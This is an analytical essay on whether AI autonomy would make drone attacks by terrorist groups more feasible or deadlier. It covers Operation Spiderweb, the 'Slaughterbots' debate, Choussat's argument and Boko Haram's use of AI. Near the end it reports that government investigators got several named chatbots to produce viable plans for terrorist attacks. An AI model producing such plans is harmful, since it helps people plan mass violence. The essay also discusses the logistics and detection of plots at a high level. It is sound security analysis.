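Most of the difficulty lay in planning the operation and gathering intelligence for it. Borsari attributes its success to planning, creativity and deception. Militarnyi credits the operation's design and says the drones did not act as a collective. Lawfare also cites technical skill and "no small amount of luck". Ukraine also had a state intelligence service to find the aircraft and work out where to hit them. Kallenborn and Sullivan conclude that a non-state group would find an operation this complex "quite difficult" to copy.

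Autonomy would, however, help a terrorist group that had managed the smuggling more than it would have helped Ukraine. RUSI reports that Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators in a single year, so it could spare a hundred or so for one morning, which hardly any terrorist group could do. Lawfare describes a fully autonomous strike of this sort as increasingly probable. A smaller attack close to home would not need an 18-month smuggling campaign, but it would also need fewer pilots, so autonomy would add less.

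### An attack with nobody at the controls

Autonomy might also help terrorists by removing the operator from the scene. The Strategist argues that this eliminates several things that make plots fail. An absent attacker need not fear being caught on the spot. A machine does not panic at the sound of sirens or hesitate when a child comes into view, and it cannot inform on accomplices or talk them out of the attack.

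Piloted drones already give attackers most of the distance from their targets that autonomy would. Spiderweb's pilots sat thousands of kilometres from some of their targets, and even an ordinary FPV pilot can be 20 km away. Radio signals can reveal a pilot's location, and CNAS describes both armies in Ukraine tracking drone operators and attacking them. But most police forces have no comparable ability, and investigators never identified the people behind the drone intrusions at American bases in 2024. Autonomy would therefore add more to the safety of an insurgent facing an army than to that of a terrorist in a peaceful city.

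A remote pilot watches the target until the end and can still call off the attack, while the user of a fully autonomous drone makes the last decision at launch. Autonomy therefore removes a chance to hesitate, but nobody knows how many attacks hesitation has prevented. It can't be relied on to save anyone, since the men who drove into crowds in Nice and New Orleans could see the people in front of them and carried on. Fully autonomous attacks also don't necessarily kill many people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a one-off Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in which ten drones with no human in the loop reportedly killed two soldiers.

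The point about accomplices is probably the most serious of The Strategist's arguments, given how many plots police have stopped before any drone flew.

If each member of a plot independently has a 10% chance of giving it away, a plot with nine members has a 39% chance of staying secret, and a plot with three has a 73% chance. Cutting the crew from nine to three, as Swarmer's software does, would nearly double the chance of staying secret.

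That sum counts only the risk from people, but using many drones adds other risks. Somebody has to buy, store, test and arm them, and each step can attract attention. Kallenborn and his colleagues list bulk purchases, interest in software for controlling several drones and experiments with drones as warning signs, and they want sellers to check who is buying in quantity. Explosives are even harder to get unnoticed. The Strategist concedes that Australia controls them tightly and that the threat from them "must not be overstated". A plotter who replaces six pilots with software still needs a munition for every drone meant to explode.

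A shortage of pilots did not stop the foiled plots on record, though it may have kept others from starting.

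## Would autonomy put mass-casualty attacks within a terrorist group's reach?

Terrorists can already kill dozens of people with a truck or a gun. The most alarming claim about autonomous drones is that they would let a group kill thousands, because the number of drones in an attack would no longer depend on the number of pilots. Researchers have argued about this since 2017, when a short film brought the claim to a very large audience.

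### The "Slaughterbots" debate

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, released the film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In it, armies build tiny drones that recognise faces and kill, terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to a US government publication on drone swarms.

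The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wants a treaty against such weapons. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017) that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software can repeat a task any number of times. He expects killing to scale in the same way once machines select the targets. He thought the drones in the film would take serious engineering but no research breakthroughs, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce them in under two years.

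The comparison with Google holds for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but not for the drones themselves, because somebody still has to build, arm and move each one. Russell's case for a treaty depends on this need for hardware. He said chemical weapons are not hard to make, but the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market, and he thought a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same.

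Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought it worked well as propaganda and badly as an argument. He accepted that the technology existed but rejected four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
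- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He pointed out that the American government was already working on ways to jam, catch and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell had said earlier that month that he knew of no effective countermeasure to a very large swarm, and that defending drones would have to be in place everywhere an attack might come. The two men were partly discussing different problems, since chicken wire can protect a window but Russell was thinking about protecting something more like a city.

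Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark then wrote a point-by-point reply to Scharre. Scharre's final response, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), was conciliatory. He wrote that people could agree about what was technically feasible and still disagree about what the technology would lead to, because that depended on politics and institutions as much as on engineering.

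In the weeks before Scharre's forecast, non-state groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a tanker in the Red Sea. He expected more attacks like these, on a larger scale, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms. He thought it unlikely that such groups would get enough drones, or capable enough ones, to reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction". His forecast about numbers has held up well, given Hamas's use of drones in 2023 and the later surge in the Sahel, but there is much less sign of the autonomy he expected.

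Before the debate began, Russell conceded to Crowder that anyone with only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were then more effective than software. He said autonomy becomes necessary at tens of thousands of drones. If Scharre is right that terrorists cannot get anywhere near that many, autonomy would seem to add very little to the terrorist threat.

However, a small cell can't find even a few dozen pilots, and software could let it launch 50 or 100 armed drones together at moving targets without them. Such an attack could be terrible, but it would be far smaller than the one in the film.

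### What a hobbyist can build

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, seems at first to take a different view. He visited a selective American high school to find out how hard it would be to build a simple autonomous weapon. Every student there had to design a small robot that could get through a maze. A class had once taken two years to build a robot tour guide, but by the time of his visit, better free software and components had cut that to nine weeks. He also found trained image-recognition software online within seconds. He concluded that the technology for lethal autonomous weapons was already available to individuals, and asked what would stop a technically minded terrorist from releasing a swarm of them in a crowd.

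Scharre had said much the same in his criticism of the film, where he wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into "crude autonomous weapons" was "already too ubiquitous to stop" and compared it with terrorists' use of cars. His two positions are consistent because they concern different weapons. He thinks a capable amateur could make a few crude ones, but that no terrorist group could make thousands of good ones or get them from an army.

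The book's evidence only partly supports the first claim. It shows that the know-how is easy to find, but the students had a good teacher and a well-equipped workshop, and they didn't have to make a machine that worked reliably outdoors among strangers. In *Army of None*, a Carnegie Council talk the same year, Scharre described an experiment at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which ten small drones fought ten others. He said high school students could have built the aircraft, but the powerful part was the software that made them work together.

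His views have changed less than the technology. In October 2025 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that autonomy ends the need for one pilot per drone, so one person might launch a swarm of 100. He thought cheap drones and easily copied software would help weaker actors most, since they no longer have to buy aeroplanes to have air power. But he still saw limits in production, transport and maintenance.

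He also guessed that armies would not use small tactical swarms for another 15 to 20 years, but Ukrainian units were already flying groups of three. His doubts about terrorists therefore need to rest on the difficulty of getting and arming the drones, not on his forecast of how quickly the software will improve.

He said in the same interview that swarms are "not really the scary stuff". He worries more about AI helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The ranking makes sense because a pathogen can spread from one victim to the next and malicious software can copy itself, whereas an attacker has to supply every drone.

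### Attackers who don't care whom they kill

Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, revived a modified version of the film's argument in July. He argues that a terrorist may need much less AI than an army does. A military drone has to tell friends from enemies, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Choussat thinks this is why people still choose most targets in Ukraine. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random would need none of these abilities. In his view, engineering is now a smaller obstacle to such weapons than ethics and the fact that armies have better uses for their money.

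Autonomous targeting is easier for an attacker who is happy to kill anyone in a crowd, because the false matches that would ruin a search for one politician wouldn't matter to him. But he also has less use for a drone, since its main advantage over a truck is that it can reach a particular person or a protected place.

Readers raised this objection when the essay appeared on the online forum LessWrong as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One commenter argued that a rifle or a truck lets a terrorist kill far more people for the same effort, and that drones make more sense for assassinations. Choussat conceded that terrorists might find such drones harder to get and use than a truck, but replied that drones could threaten many more people with a small amount of explosive and that their shock value would attract terrorists anyway. His point about shock is plausible, given how much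 panic drones cause, but drones could threaten that many people only if the attacker already had a huge fleet.

Choussat says the technology is "already—or very nearly—ready for practical use". He reasons that the separate parts exist, some of them are cheap, and they now need to be put together. He allows that a cheap, complete system may still be years away.

A commenter called this "a very hard engineering problem" that needs a lot of trial and error. Terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers, and intelligence services watch them closely. Guidance software used in the war in Ukraine has needed years of testing even with a state's resources, which supports the commenter's view. The comparison isn't exact, because military drones have harder jobs than Choussat's would. Still, the prices of the parts are a poor guide to how long it takes to make them work together, and a group that tests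 its weapons in the open risks discovery.

Even at $1,000 each, 10,000 drones would cost a terrorist group $10 million before explosives, storage and staff. Operation Spiderweb needed 18 months of smuggling for about 100 drones. Kallenborn notes in the Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* that Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, so controlling large numbers is possible. But Intel is one of the world's largest chipmakers, and its drones were unarmed.

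Choussat writes that terrorists "won't be the first" to have this technology. He expects armies to mass-produce it, after which terrorist groups would more likely smuggle it or receive it from a friendly state than build the fleet themselves. His precedent is the Shahed, which was expensive to develop but became so cheap that the Houthis now use such drones.

State sponsorship is the most convincing part of Choussat's argument, because the deadliest groups have often got their drones from states. But needing a sponsor also narrows the threat. Iran has armed the Houthis, Hezbollah and Hamas, which hold or have held territory and can expect retaliation. A state that supplies a weapon capable of killing thousands has to worry about retaliation too. Choussat answers that small mobile cells would be well placed to survive a counterattack. They may be, but they have the least money and storage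 space, and a sponsor would have the least control over them.

**Could defenders stop them?** Choussat thinks that existing defences can protect a particular site but not a whole city, and that defenders have to install them before they know where the attack will come. He seems right, because any city has far more people outdoors than a government could guard.

Autonomy also helps defenders, and Ukraine's interceptor drones already use AI to hit Shaheds. Choussat, answering a reader's question about this, said that intercepting a drone with a similar one is inefficient and that an attacker can concentrate everything on one spot. Ukraine's defense also relies on a wartime army and constant practice, so its success does not show that a city at peace could do the same.

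However, all the defences in his essay apply only after the drones have taken off. Police have stopped most known plots in peaceful countries well before that, and one of his critics noted that the more complicated a plot is, the more chances they have to catch it. Buying and arming thousands of drones would give them many such chances.

Most armed groups want something besides deaths, such as territory, recruits or a change of government, and killing a city's people at random would usually make these harder to get. That doesn't restrain every group, since jihadists have often attacked crowds without caring who was in them. The argument applies best to groups that govern people or hope to, which are also the most likely to be able to afford a fleet of drones.

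A cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, scientists and an interest in mass death, would be the clearest exception. One of Choussat's readers thinks that no violent non-state group today matches Aum's sophistication and that another like it is unlikely, though not impossible. That seems a fair description of the remaining risk, which nobody has a good way to quantify.

Choussat expects these weapons to be most useful to rogue states that want a deterrent. His case is much stronger for them than for terrorist groups, because a weak state has factories, can store drones openly and may gain from threatening an attack without carrying it out.

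### Would terrorists adopt autonomy?

In his Carnegie Council talk, Scharre said that some of the strongest resistance to autonomy in the US military came from service members. By his account, the Navy shelved an experimental stealth drone because its pilots did not want it. He thought terrorist groups might see autonomy "very differently". They have no pilots' careers to protect, but they have other reasons to keep a person in control. The Islamic State valued drones partly for the video, which needs a link to the operator. A group that wants credit for killing a particular official also has reason to make sure the drone finds the right person.

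Forecasters have long expected terrorists to take up AI drones. A February 2018 report, summarised by War on the Rocks, predicted that AI would give unskilled terrorists advanced weapons and let them attack with coordinated swarms. Nearly nine years later, the best evidence of terrorists adopting AI concerns uses other than drones.

For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her the group had begun using AI years earlier. According to the article's introduction, AI has improved the group's operations and made it deadlier.

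Juelich also cites a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress. The office's investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. Choussat had told LessWrong readers that he doubted he could get Claude to write up a drone attack on a city even if he wanted to. This result suggests he was too confident in Claude's safeguards.

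A terrorist group's quick adoption of chatbots shows that it is willing to experiment, but it is weak evidence that the group could put AI on a drone. A group can start using a chatbot in an afternoon with only a phone and an internet connection. Unlike software that steers a drone, the chatbot only advises a person, who must still find the materials, do the work and carry out the attack.

Chatbots could help a group write guidance software, so coding is probably becoming less of a barrier, but they cannot supply testing facilities or explosives.

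In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Subrahmanian (2026) writes that AI will not transform terrorism overnight, and that it will more likely lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning while also strengthening counterterrorism. This is compatible with Juelich's findings, because one group can adopt a tool early and benefit from it while terrorism as a whole changes gradually.

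None of the attacks discussed here is a well-documented case of a terrorist drone using onboard AI to choose or follow its target. The general claim attached to Solano's article, that such use is increasing, comes with no named group or attack as an example.

The absence of known terrorist attacks with such drones is only moderately reassuring. From the ground, a drone that steers itself in the final approach looks much like one with a good pilot. Ukrainian investigators needed wreckage from several attacks before they concluded that AI had chosen the targets, and an army in the Sahel that has just lost a base may not have anyone to examine the wreckage. The first terrorist use could easily go unnoticed for some time, especially if the drone worked no better than a piloted one.
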